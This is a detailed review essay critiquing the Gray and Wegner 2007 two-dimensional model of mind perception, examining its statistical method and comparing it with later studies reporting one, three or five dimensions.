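# Critiques of the Gray and Wegner two-dimensional model of mind perception

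## The 2007 survey and how its two dimensions were calculated

Mind perception is judging which mental capacities another being has, and how much of each. People do it when they wonder whether a frog feels pain or a newborn remembers anything. Researchers study the capacities people attribute to other beings, which may differ from the ones those beings have.

The best-known account of mind perception is *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, a one-page paper by Gray, Gray and Wegner published in *Science* in 2007. Earlier work had generally assumed that things have more or less mind on a single scale. The three Harvard psychologists argued that people judge minds on two scales, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure. Agency is the capacity to plan and act, including self-control, morality and memory. In this model, an infant ranks high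 in experience and low in agency, while God ranks low in experience and high in agency.

Later researchers kept the general method but changed parts of it, and they found different numbers of dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman's *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (2017) reported three. Malle's *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* (2019) also reported three, two of which sometimes split to make five. Tzelios, Williams and colleagues' *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022) reported one. Much of the disagreement comes from what the 2007 respondents did and how a statistical procedure turned their answers into two dimensions.

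### What the respondents judged

The study ran on a public website. Visitors saw photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters, meaning the beings or things whose minds a study asks people to judge. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that interacts with people through gaze, facial expressions and babble.

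Each visitor then picked a survey from a menu of 24. Eighteen surveys each covered only one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or remembering things. The other six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In each survey, respondents answered the same question for all 78 possible pairs of the 13 characters. In the pain survey, for example, they rated whether the five-year-old girl or the chimpanzee was more capable of feeling pain, on a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle.

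This format yields only relative ratings. A low average for hunger means that respondents rated a character lower than the others, but it doesn't show whether they thought the character could feel any hunger at all. Gray and colleagues later rescaled the results to the 0-to-1 scale on the well-known chart.

Participants completed 2,399 surveys, an average of about 100 responses to each survey. The 2,040 participants were volunteers who followed links from other research groups and from lists of online psychology studies. According to the paper's supplement, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, 64 percent were female, 78 percent white and 70 percent Christian, with an average age of 30.

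### From ratings to two dimensions

For each survey, Gray and colleagues first averaged each character's relative ratings across the 12 comparisons in which it appeared and across everyone who had completed the survey. The 18 capacity surveys together produced a table with 13 rows, one per character, and 18 columns, one per capacity. They then searched for dimensions using only these 234 averages.

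The next step was to calculate the correlation for each of the 153 possible pairs of the 18 columns. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. If the characters that rank high for hunger also rank high for fear, and the low ones also rank low, the correlation between the two columns is close to 1.

Principal component analysis condenses those correlations. It first rescales the 18 capacities so that each contributes one unit of variation, for a total of 18. The first component is the weighted sum of capacities that captures the most variation among the characters. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

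A capacity's loading on a component is its correlation with that component. UCLA's online seminar on the method uses an eight-question survey about anxiety over statistics software as an example. The item "Statistics makes me cry" has a loading of .659 on the first component. Squaring that gives .434, so the component accounts for about 43 percent of the variation in answers to that item. The squared loadings of all eight items add up to 3.057. This sum is the component's eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the component captures. Each item contributes one unit of variation, so the component captures 3.057 of the 8 units, or about 38 percent.

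In the 2007 data, the first component had an eigenvalue of 15.85 out of 18, or 88 percent of the variation, and the second had an eigenvalue of 1.46, or 8 percent. Gray and colleagues kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should capture more variation than a single capacity does. Only these two met that threshold, and the eigenvalues of all the others added up to less than 0.7.

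The last step was to rotate the components. Two components can serve as the axes of a chart on which each capacity is a point, with its two loadings as coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the points. Gray and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps the axes at right angles and turns them until the loadings are, as far as possible, either high or low. Researchers rotate because the first unrotated component tends to reflect every variable to some extent, which makes it hard to name.

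After rotation, eleven capacities loaded more heavily on the axis that Gray and colleagues called Experience: hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Seven loaded more heavily on Agency: self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Some capacities loaded clearly on one axis, such as hunger (.97 on Experience and .15 on Agency) and self-control (.18 and .97). Others, as Malle later pointed out, loaded almost equally on both, such as consciousness (.71 and .69) and thought (.68 and .73).

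### What the 88 and 8 percent measure

Gray and colleagues assigned the 88 percent to Experience and the 8 percent to Agency, but those shares do not fit the loadings published in their supplement. The squares of the 18 Experience loadings add up to about 8.7, and those of the 18 Agency loadings to about 8.6. The total variance is 18 units, so each rotated dimension accounts for roughly 48 percent of it.

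The difference comes from rotation, which redistributes the captured variation between the components without changing the total. Both 8.7 plus 8.6 and 15.85 plus 1.46 come to about 17.3. In UCLA's example, varimax rotation likewise changes sums of 2.511 and 0.499 to 1.521 and 1.489. The 88 and 8 percent therefore describe the components before they were rotated into the axes named Experience and Agency.

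Readers can check this by rotating the axes back 45 degrees, which changes a capacity's loadings from *a* and *b* to (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Doing this for all 18 capacities gives eigenvalues of 15.83 and 1.46, which match the published ones to within rounding.

| Capacity | Experience (published) | Agency (published) | First component before rotation (calculated) | Second component before rotation (calculated) |
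|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 | .79 | .58 |
| Fear | .93 | .31 | .88 | .44 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 | .92 | .34 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 | .99 | .01 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 | 1.00 | −.04 |
| Memory | .33 | .91 | .88 | −.41 |
| Morality | .35 | .93 | .91 | −.41 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 | .81 | −.56 |

Before rotation, every capacity loads at .79 or higher on the first component, which looks very much like a general scale from little mind to much mind. The case for two dimensions depends on the second component, which accounts for 8 percent of the variation and contrasts hunger, fear and pain with self-control, morality and memory.

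Consciousness and thought, both near-ties, are almost pure measures of the general component. The loadings imply a correlation of about .99 between them, yet they were assigned to different dimensions. Consciousness was assigned to the same dimension as hunger, although their implied correlation is only about .79. Even hunger and self-control, the two capacities furthest apart, correlate positively, at about .3.

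The rotated and unrotated axes describe the same points equally well, so the choice between them is a matter of interpretation. But according to UCLA's seminar, varimax is poorly suited to detecting an overall factor, because it divides the variation of a major factor among lesser ones.

### The link to moral judgment

Gray and colleagues computed each character's scores on Experience and Agency, then correlated these scores with the characters' average ratings on each of the six personal judgments. Four judgments correlated with both dimensions, at between .38 and .72: liking a character, wanting to save it from destruction, wanting to make it happy, and thinking it likely to have a soul. Gray and colleagues suggested that people's use of both dimensions in these judgments could explain why mind had traditionally seemed to lie on one scale.

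The other two judgments each correlated mainly with a different dimension. Respondents to one survey judged which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Their answers correlated .82 with Agency and .22 with Experience. Respondents to another survey judged which character it would be more painful to harm if they had to harm one of them. Those answers correlated .85 with Experience and .26 with Agency. Gray and colleagues connected this pattern to an old distinction in ethics between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. They took agency to bring responsibility and experience to bring rights.

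In Harvard's *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a news article on the study, Kurt Gray said that beliefs about capital punishment, abortion and torture rest on perceptions of the two dimensions. He gave the example of the man in a persistent vegetative state. Withdrawing life support feels wrong to people who see him as having feelings, but it troubles them less if they see only firing neurons. Weisman and colleagues recount that within a decade, researchers were using the two dimensions to explain the objectification of women, unease about humanlike robots, and features of autism and psychopathy.

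The moral correlations are large, but each is based on only 13 data points, one per character. If the characters are treated as a sample of all the beings people might judge, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the .82 correlation runs from about .49 to .94.

### Weaknesses in the design

The same shortage of characters affects the dimensions themselves. With 18 capacities and only 13 characters, the analysis can produce at most 12 components with an eigenvalue above zero. Even if the ratings had no structure, those 12 eigenvalues would add up to 18, an average of 1.5. The second component's eigenvalue was 1.46, which is above the cutoff of 1 but below that average.

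Statisticians have long distrusted the cutoff. As *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains, sampling error can push eigenvalues above 1 when no further dimension exists, so the rule regularly keeps too many. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps only components larger than those found in random or shuffled data of the same size. By the arithmetic above, only the first dimension in the 2007 ratings would pass that test. But the test is harsh here because the first component accounted for 15.85 of the 18 units, leaving little for the second, which accounted for about two thirds of the remainder. Weisman and colleagues also recovered two very similar dimensions when they repeated the study with new respondents. The contrast between the dimensions is therefore probably not due to who answered in 2007. However, both studies used the same 13 characters, and characters such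 as God and the infant contribute much of that contrast.

In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) had already criticised the combination of methods used in the 2007 study, which extracted principal components, kept those with eigenvalues above 1, and applied varimax rotation. They objected that principal component analysis mixes the variation that capacities share with the variation peculiar to each. This matters little for the 2007 study, because the two retained components account for between 82 and 99 percent of the variation in every capacity. Their objection to varimax is more serious. Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, so the resulting dimensions cannot correlate, whatever the data. Insofar as the Harvard article called the two dimensions independent, it was describing a property of the method. Preacher and MacCallum recommend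 oblique rotation, which lets dimensions correlate and shows by how much.

The Agency group is also mixed. Self-control and planning fit the name, but memory and emotion recognition are not obviously ways of acting. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a later experiment in which participants rated the same 18 capacities after playing a game. Two similar dimensions emerged, but morality moved to Experience and consciousness to Agency. Morality had been one of the clearest members of the 2007 Agency group, at .93 on Agency against .35 on Experience, so even capacities that were not near-ties can change groups.

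Averaging removed individual respondents from the analysis. Gray and colleagues did compare groups, splitting respondents by nine traits such as gender, politics and religious belief. Of 234 comparisons, 23 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Respondents who were more religious, for instance, saw more agency in God and less in the dog and the chimpanzee. But these comparisons scored every group with the weights from the pooled analysis, so they could show that a group placed a character higher or lower but not that it organised mental capacities differently. The design also did not require any respondent to judge more than one capacity. Hunger and fear are grouped together in the 2007 results because the people who ranked characters on hunger and the mostly different people who ranked them on fear produced similar orders.

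## Comparing characters or comparing capacities

The 2007 respondents ranked 13 characters on one capacity at a time. Weisman and colleagues argue that this task can show how people sort beings, but not how they divide up mental life. If one group of people ranked vehicles by top speed and another ranked them by price, the two orders would look much alike, with bicycles near the bottom and jets near the top. That would not show that people think of speed and price as the same kind of thing. Likewise, similar rankings for joy and pain do not show that anyone sees a connection between the two.

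Weisman and colleagues also had reason to expect finer divisions, because developmental psychologists who study how children understand other minds distinguish perception, emotion and desire. All three would fall under experience in the 2007 model.

### One character, forty capacities

Their own studies reversed the task. Each participant saw a photograph of one character and rated how capable it was of 40 things, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (highly). The list contained close variants of all 18 capacities from the 2007 study and 22 others, including seeing, hearing, free will, guilt and doing computations. If the people who credit a robot with memory also tend to credit it with hearing, people probably see the two capacities as related. The participants were US adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In study 1 they took a median of only 2.67 minutes, or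 about four seconds per rating.

In study 1 (n = 405), about half the participants rated a beetle and the rest rated a robot. Weisman and colleagues chose these two because people disagree about what they can do, and ratings must vary between participants to be correlated. Study 2 (n = 406) repeated study 1 with new participants. In study 3 (n = 200), each person rated the beetle and the robot side by side. The paper's methods section gives n = 400, apparently because the analysis counted each person twice, once per character. Weisman's doctoral dissertation, *The Development of Conceptual Representations of Mental Life* (2019), describes this double counting. Study 4 (n = 431) used 21 characters, from a human adult to a stapler, with about 20 people rating each.

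Weisman and colleagues used factor analysis, which resembles principal component analysis but separates the variation that capacities share from the variation specific to each. They kept a dimension if it had an eigenvalue above 1, accounted for more than 5 percent of the variance, and was the dimension on which at least one capacity had its highest loading. Exactly three dimensions met these criteria in every study, and Weisman and colleagues named them body, heart and mind. The table gives some of the loadings from study 1.

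| Capacity | Dimension in 2007 | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hungry | Experience | .92 | −.01 | −.06 |
| Experiencing pain | Experience | .92 | .09 | .02 |
| Having free will | Not on the list | .71 | .35 | .09 |
| Feeling embarrassed | Experience | .20 | .85 | −.02 |
| Experiencing pride | Experience | .29 | .84 | .05 |
| Telling right from wrong | Agency | −.04 | .62 | .31 |
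| Exercising self-restraint | Agency | .24 | .57 | .30 |
| Remembering things | Agency | −.20 | .18 | .71 |
| Communicating with others | Agency | −.03 | .21 | .64 |
| Working toward a goal | Agency | .09 | .17 | .62 |
| Seeing things | Not on the list | .35 | −.08 | .63 |
| Doing computations | Not on the list | −.73 | .21 | .42 |

Body covers hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. Heart covers social emotions such as embarrassment, pride and guilt. Mind covers perception, memory and the pursuit of goals.

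The capacities in each of the 2007 dimensions no longer all grouped together. Of the seven original agency capacities, memory, communication and planning (reworded as working toward a goal) fell under mind. Morality, self-control and emotion recognition fell under heart, and thought shifted between heart and body. Two new agency items, free will and intentions, tended to fall under body, although intentions loaded almost equally on all three dimensions in study 4. Weisman and colleagues had not expected free will to group with hunger. They suggest that participants understood free will as the power to start moving without an outside cause, which animals have, rather than as rational self-determination.

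In study 1 the three dimensions captured 62 percent of the variation in the ratings: 25 percent for body, 24 for heart and 13 for mind. In study 4 they captured 74 percent: 31 for body, 25 for heart and 19 for mind. The 2017 paper reports larger shares (36 to 40 percent for body, 26 to 31 for heart and 16 to 20 for mind), which appear to be shares of the variation captured by a preliminary 13-dimension solution.

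The finding of three dimensions depends little on the rule used to decide how many to retain. When Weisman reanalysed the data, parallel analysis gave three dimensions in studies 1 to 3 and four in study 4. A rule that trades goodness of fit against simplicity gave four or five. But the extra dimensions each captured 4 percent or less of the shared variation, and no capacity loaded most strongly on any of them. The result does not depend on varimax rotation either, since oblique rotation produced a similar structure.

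### Putting the longer list into the 2007 task

The new studies used a different task and a different list of capacities from the 2007 survey, and either change could have produced the third dimension. Weisman and colleagues ran two supplementary studies to find out which one did.

Study S1 (n = 248) repeated the 2007 survey, with 10 to 17 people per capacity. It also removed a possible source of bias by replacing the 2007 descriptions with brief labels. Those descriptions had included statements that the man in a vegetative state did not appear to communicate, for example, and that many people see God as the ultimate source of knowledge. Two dimensions close to experience and agency still emerged, and after rotation they accounted for similar shares of the variance (39 and 42 percent). Pride, embarrassment, personality and rage moved from experience to agency, although all four had also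 been near the boundary in 2007.

Study S2 (n = 549) was the decisive control, keeping the 13 characters and the paired comparisons but replacing the 18 capacities with the list of 40. Two dimensions emerged again, rather than body, heart and mind, which indicates that the longer list was not responsible for those three. The agency dimension included telling right from wrong (.95), recognising someone (.88) and remembering things (.79), while the experience dimension was led by pain and fear (both .87) and hunger (.83). The heart capacities split between the two, with guilt and pride under agency and happiness and love under experience.

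S2 shows that the longer list was not enough to produce three dimensions. It does not show which feature of the 2007 task limited the result to two, because S2 differed from the other studies in several ways at once. Participants in S2 compared characters in pairs, while those in studies 1 to 4 rated them on a scale. The 13 characters in S2 included God and a dead woman, whom study 4 left out. The S2 analysis used averages for each character, as in 2007, while studies 1 to 4 used individual people's answers.

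### Two models for two purposes

Weisman and colleagues suggest that people face two problems: organising the many capacities a single mind might have, and organising the many beings they meet. Body, heart and mind may serve for the capacities, and experience and agency for the beings. The researchers do not conclude that the 2007 model is wrong, and in Stanford News' *Stanford scholars probe how Americans think about mental life*, Weisman said that the two frameworks could work together in social reasoning.

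Weisman and colleagues use moral judgment as their main example. In the 2007 account, an observer of a harmful act considers what the perpetrator did (agency) and what the victim felt (experience). Weisman and colleagues call this a skeletal understanding of the event. The observer may also want to know what each person saw and knew, which concerns the mind, or whether they showed restraint and consideration, which concerns the heart. The observer may even consider the victim's agency, such as whether they provoked the attack, or the attacker's experience, such as whether they feel remorse. On this view, people alternate between working out who is the agent and who is the patient and considering the body, heart and mind of each.

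The proposal is plausible, but Weisman and colleagues offer it as speculation, and none of their studies 1 to 4 measured moral judgments. The 2007 survey did measure them, and it found that experience and agency correlated with judgments about punishment and harm, which is still evidence that both matter for morality. Heather Gray supplied information and materials for the replication. Kurt Gray does not appear to have published a reply to the 2017 critique or to the later one-dimension finding.

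### Differences between characters in the new studies

The critique of the 2007 study also applies in part to the studies that replaced it. Studies 1 to 3 pooled the ratings of the beetle with those of the robot. Suppose everyone rates the beetle 5 for hunger, 5 for tiredness and 1 for computation, and the robot 0, 0 and 6. People agree completely about each character, but in the pooled data hunger and tiredness correlate perfectly, and both correlate at −1 with computation. A factor analysis would combine the three into one dimension that measures only the difference between the beetle and the robot.

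The actual body dimension looks partly like this. Doing computations loads on it at −.73, −.73 and −.79 in studies 1 to 3, although nobody would normally call inability to calculate a bodily sensation. *Varieties of experience* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2016), a conference paper covering studies 1, 3 and 4, described this dimension as a continuum from bodily needs to non-bodily computation and added that judgments about biological life might have played an especially large role. The same contrast could explain why free will groups with hunger, if people attribute some free will to beetles and little to robots.

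Study 4 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With 21 characters, computation's loading on body shrinks to −.40, but its highest loading is now on heart (.51), which makes no more sense. Weisman acknowledges that most of the variation in study 4 came from differences between characters rather than disagreement about any one of them. To that extent, body, heart and mind also describe how people sort beings.

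The obvious remedy is to analyse each character separately. Weisman and colleagues preregistered this plan (recorded it in advance) for studies 1 and 2, but later dropped it as fundamentally flawed. Analysing one character can reveal only dimensions on which its raters disagree. If nearly everyone thinks that robots never feel hunger or pain, the robot ratings vary too little for a body dimension to emerge, however clearly people separate bodily sensations from other capacities. The plan would also have ruled out study 3's side-by-side comparison and study 4's wider range of characters.

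That is a fair reason not to rely only on separate analyses of each character. Weisman and colleagues did run them, though, and describe the results as generally consistent with the pooled ones. The most reliable finding for each character was a distinction between emotional experience (heart) and perceptual experience (mind). So this distinction, which the 2007 model lacks, does not depend on pooling. The evidence for body as a separate dimension depends more on the contrast between animals and machines.

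Other researchers who analysed one kind of mind at a time have sometimes found two dimensions and sometimes three, so the 2007 format is not the only one that can produce two. In an experiment in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people rated a single robot on the 2007 capacities. The analysis produced three dimensions (experience, agency, and a mixture of emotion understanding and morality) before the researchers restricted it to two. *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions* reports two dimensions for a club and a company but three for their members. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, recovered experience and agency for both human and divine minds among 186 American adults and 202 Canadian students. *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2023) also supports two dimensions, using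 a rating scale that 181 people completed.

### Changing only the order of judging

Tzelios and colleagues tested the effect of judging order more directly. In four studies at a university in Sydney, groups of 37 to 156 psychology students rated 40 or 43 characters on six or nine capacities. Every student rated every character on every capacity. In studies 1 and 2a, students rated one character on all the capacities before moving to the next, much as in Weisman and colleagues' task. In studies 2b and 3, they rated all the characters on one capacity before moving to the next, which is closer to the 2007 survey.

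Studies 2a and 2b provide the cleanest comparison because they used the same characters and capacities, and each student was randomly assigned to one of the two. The first principal component accounted for 83 percent of the variation when students judged character by character and 82 percent when they judged capacity by capacity. The figures for studies 1 and 3 were 85 and 80 percent. Tzelios and colleagues conclude that people place other beings on a single line, from no mind (a rock or a chair) to a highly developed mind (an adult human).

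They counted the dimensions by applying nine retention rules to 500 resampled versions of each data set, made by drawing participants at random with replacement. One dimension was the most common result in 34 of the 36 combinations of rule and study. The two exceptions came from a single rule, which most often gave two dimensions in studies 1 and 2a. The nine rules provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because seven are variants of one procedure and differ only in how large a step they require before they stop counting.

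The order of judging seems to have made little difference here, but the analysis was unlikely to detect one. Tzelios and colleagues averaged the ratings across students before extracting components, as the 2007 study did. Averaging preserves differences between characters but removes those between raters, which are part of what studies 1 to 4 of the 2017 paper drew on. Still, the result counts against a simple version of the 2017 explanation, in which rating one character on many capacities is enough to produce three dimensions.

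### One dimension or two from similar numbers

The disagreement with the 2007 survey is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. Before rotation, the first component in 2007 accounted for 88 percent of the variation, more than in any of the four Sydney studies, so by that measure the 2007 ratings were closer to one-dimensional. They yielded two dimensions because a second component, with 8 percent of the variation, met the rule for retaining components.

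Whether such a component passes the 2007 threshold of 1 unit depends on the number of capacities. Eight percent of the variation comes to 1.46 units with 18 capacities but only about 0.5 with six. In studies 2a and 2b, all the components after the first added up to 1.0 and 1.1 units, so a second component would have needed almost all of that to pass.

Some of the rules that Tzelios and colleagues used are stricter still. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the average length of the corresponding piece when a stick is broken at random into as many pieces as there are capacities. With six capacities, the second-longest piece averages 24 percent of the stick. In the six-capacity studies, the first component left only 17 to 20 percent of the variance, so a second component could not have passed this rule. The ratings establish that one general dimension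 dominates, but they are weak evidence against a smaller second one.

The short lists of capacities also limited which dimensions could emerge. Studies 2a and 2b covered memory, self-control, morality, hunger, pain and desire. In the body-heart-mind model, three of these belong to body, two to heart and only memory to mind, and a single capacity cannot show that a separate group exists. Study 1 added sensing the environment, perceiving the surroundings and awareness of time, which gave a mind dimension a better chance of appearing, but it still found only one dimension. None of the four lists included pride, guilt or embarrassment, the clearest heart capacities. Tzelios and colleagues accept that their 11 capacities may not cover all of mental life and that a longer list might change the structure.

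The choice of characters also enlarged the general dimension. The cast included a rock, a chair, a cyclone, a dead person and a fertilised egg. When some characters are rated low on everything and adults are rated high on everything, all capacities correlate. The 2016 paper by Weisman and colleagues shows a similar increase. Before rotation, the first dimension had an eigenvalue of about 15 out of 40 when the characters were a beetle and a robot, and almost 23 when there were 21 characters, including a car and a stapler. Three dimensions still remained, so including inert objects does not hide finer distinctions when the list of capacities is long and the analysis uses individual answers.

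Tzelios and colleagues cite work by Callahan and colleagues, whose participants rated 36 nonhuman animals, and no objects, on 40 capacities. The result was different again, with one dimension of emotional traits such as guilt and shame and a second of cognitive traits such as intelligence. Rocks and chairs are suitable characters for studying how people separate things with minds from things without them, but they are less useful for learning how people distinguish one kind of mind from another.

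Tzelios and colleagues recommend combining their wide range of characters with the longer lists of capacities. A person rating 43 characters on 40 capacities would make 1,720 ratings, compared with 240 in studies 2a and 2b, so they suggest spreading the work over several sessions.

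## Which capacities are on the list

An analysis of ratings can group only the capacities that researchers asked about, and a single item cannot form a group of its own. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, sees this problem in the 2007 survey. Its 18 capacities included no form of perception, such as seeing or hearing, and only one item on morality. Malle argues that planning, memory and morality looked like one dimension, agency, because the list had too few items to separate them.

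In 2006, a year before the *Science* paper, Kozak, Marsh and Daniel Wegner developed a scale from ratings of ten capacities, which fell into three groups: emotion (including pain and pleasure), intention (doing things on purpose, planning, having goals) and cognition (consciousness, memory, thought). In the 2007 results, planning, memory and thought all fell under agency. FORRT's *What do i think you're doing?* records a later replication of the 2006 paper as mixed. The replication did not reproduce one correlation, between mind attribution and the way people describe actions, but that failure has little bearing on the three groups.

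### A longer list

For study 1, Malle expanded the 2007 list to 28 items, including four on perception and four on morality (having values, having moral obligations, deserving praise or blame, and deserving punishment). Malle replaced the general item "thinking" with believing, knowing, deliberating and reasoning, and dropped consciousness, personality and embarrassment because they had not clearly belonged to either 2007 dimension. But consciousness and thought were the purest measures of the general scale from little mind to much mind, so removing them also gave that scale less weight.

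In this study, 148 undergraduates each rated one of 16 characters on a scale from 0 to 7, with about nine raters per character. The characters included a human adult, a rabbit, a city council and "the most advanced robot in 2050". Like Weisman and colleagues, Malle pooled everyone's answers, so differences between characters helped shape the dimensions here too.

The eigenvalue-above-1 rule pointed to four dimensions, although the fourth, at 1.04, barely passed. Malle relied instead on parallel analysis, which gave three.

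Parallel analysis corrects for chance correlations. If 28 capacities were uncorrelated, every eigenvalue in the population would be 1. In a sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues above 1 and others below, and the effect grows with more questions and fewer people. If 100 people answered 60 unrelated questions, the largest eigenvalue would be about 3, and about two dozen would exceed 1.

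To measure this effect, a researcher shuffles the answers to each question separately among the participants. Each question keeps its average and spread, but any real connection between questions disappears, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled table are due to chance alone. After hundreds of shuffles, the researcher compares the largest real eigenvalue with the typical largest chance eigenvalue, the second with the second, and so on, and keeps only the dimensions whose real eigenvalue is at least as large as the chance one. Malle prefers this rule because Zwick and Velicer compared several rules in 1986 and concluded that it worked best.

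In Study 2, 415 online participants each rated an average adult, a two-year-old, a cat or a home-care robot on 54 items. The eigenvalue rule indicated five dimensions, and parallel analysis again indicated three.

Study 2 is a weaker confirmation than it seems because it used only four characters. The average ratings of four characters can differ in at most three independent ways, so the study could find at most three dimensions to the extent that differences between characters drove its result. Disagreement between people rating the same character could still add dimensions. Study 1 used 16 characters, so it was not limited to three.

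### How agency divides

Malle named the three dimensions Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Affect covers bodily and emotional feelings and closely resembles the 2007 experience dimension. Moral and Mental Regulation combines moral judgment with understanding other minds and controlling one's own. Reality Interaction covers perceiving, learning, communicating and moving.

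The 2007 agency group therefore split. In study 1, morality, planning and emotion recognition (reworded as empathy) went to Moral and Mental Regulation, while memory and communication joined perception in Reality Interaction. When Malle used oblique rotation, the two dimensions still correlated at .42 in study 1, while their correlations with Affect were .21 and .18. In the later studies, the correlation between them ranged from .30 to .48 before Malle removed weak items. Someone who wanted a coarser description could reasonably merge them into something like agency.

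Malle's studies led to a 20-item questionnaire that researchers can score as three or five dimensions. The table paraphrases the items listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)*.

| Dimension (of three) | Subscale (of five) | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | Positive affect | Feeling happy; loving specific people; feeling pleasure; experiencing gratitude |
| Affect | Negative affect | Feeling pain; feeling stress; experiencing fear; feeling tired |
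| Moral and Mental Regulation | Moral cognition | Telling right from wrong; holding to moral values; praising moral acts; disapproving of immoral ones |
| Moral and Mental Regulation | Social cognition | Setting goals; planning ahead; understanding other minds; working out what someone is thinking |
| Reality Interaction | Reality interaction | Seeing and hearing; talking; learning from instruction; moving independently |

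### When three dimensions become five

The five subscales come from answers to a different question. In studies 3a and 3b, Malle asked which capacities people would want in the most advanced home robot they could imagine, one that would do chores and look after children or older adults. Study 3a had 100 participants and 60 items, and study 3b had 99 participants and 41 items. Parallel analysis allowed three or four dimensions in study 3a and two or three in study 3b. Malle chose three in both studies because the alternatives were harder to interpret.

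However, Affect now included only negative feelings, and positive social emotions moved to Moral and Mental Regulation. This makes sense for a list of capacities people want in a robot, since someone might want an affectionate robot but not one that feels stress.

Study 4 compared the two questions using 42 items. One group of 304 people judged which capacities an adult, a two-year-old, a home robot or a military robot has. Another group of 159 people said which capacities they would like a home or military robot to have. Parallel analysis gave three dimensions in both groups, and in the first group these were the familiar three.

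Among the 159, the three dimensions mixed items that had been separate in the other studies, and Malle judged the result uninterpretable. Adding a fourth dimension separated positive from negative affect and gave morality its own dimension, but other items remained mixed. With five dimensions, all the groups separated cleanly, and each dimension accounted for 10.6 to 13.2 percent of the variation.

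Malle reached five dimensions by setting aside the rule that had justified stopping at three in studies 1 and 2. Interpretability is a common reason for choosing one solution over another, but it makes the number of dimensions depend partly on which groupings the analyst recognises. A plot of the eigenvalues gave some statistical support for five, because the fourth and fifth were visibly larger than those after them. However, the sample was small for the purpose, with fewer than four people per item.

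The comparison in study 4 also changed both the question and the targets. The 304 people judged humans and robots, while the 159 considered only robots. Either change could have produced the extra dimensions. In any case, wanting a robot to have a capacity differs from thinking that it has one, and Malle found all five dimensions only in people's preferences about robots.

### How the scale was built and what it predicts

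Malle drew the items for study 4 from a pool of 62 that had each appeared at least twice in earlier data, including the 2007 and 2017 studies. Malle favoured items that had repeatedly loaded on one of the three dimensions and much less on the other two, and then removed further overlapping items, leaving 20. This is a sensible way to build a questionnaire, but items that already fit three dimensions are likely to yield three again, so the result from the 304 people is only partly independent evidence.

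The final list also omits hunger and self-control, which had the highest loadings on experience and agency in 2007. Malle had already dropped hunger from study 3b on the grounds that it plainly does not apply to robots. This makes the questionnaire better suited to research on machines but less suited to comparing machines with animals.

Malle's work met 11 of the 13 criteria in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research. Its samples were too small, with about two to eight people per initial item, short of the catalogue's standard of ten. It also lacked a test of validity, such as whether scores predict a judgment that the scale doesn't measure.

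Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, later provided some evidence of that kind. They combined six studies in which 967 people watched or met the same humanoid robot, filled in Malle's scale and said whether the robot had a mind. On a seven-point scale, each additional point on Affect was associated with 76 percent higher odds of answering yes. The figure was 40 percent for Reality Interaction and a statistically nonsignificant 8 percent for Moral and Mental Regulation. A single agency score would have combined these last two and hidden any difference between them. The data are correlational, so people may have decided that the robot had a mind first and rated its feelings afterwards.

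The scale has not replaced the older items. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe both three-part models but measure perceptions of an AI companion with the 2007 capacities. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, compiled 40 capacities from two earlier lists. *Perceived AGI* (2026) treats the number of dimensions as unsettled and adopts four as a basis for engineering.

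### Two models with three dimensions

Malle had finished the first studies when Weisman and colleagues reported three dimensions, which they called body, heart and mind. Malle took this result as support for a three-dimensional model and matched body with Affect, heart with Moral and Mental Regulation, and mind with Reality Interaction.

Malle, however, objected to the names "body", "heart" and "mind". Almost half of the capacities that load highly on body are basic emotions, such as fear and anger. Heart contains social emotions, but also telling right from wrong, self-restraint and having thoughts. He also found "mind" too vague a name for a group of perception, memory, reasoning and communication.

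These objections are fair, especially the one about heart, which oddly groups self-restraint with love. But the models would not be equivalent even with new names, because they group some capacities differently.

| Capacity | 2007 survey | Weisman and colleagues (2017) | Malle (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pain | Experience | Body | Affect |
| Feeling happy (joy in 2007) | Experience | Heart | Affect |
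| Loving someone | Not on the list | Heart | Affect |
| Telling right from wrong (morality in 2007) | Agency | Heart | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Planning or pursuing goals | Agency | Mind | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Choosing freely | Not on the list | Body | Moral and Mental Regulation |
| Communicating | Agency | Mind | Reality Interaction |
| Seeing | Not on the list | Mind | Reality Interaction |

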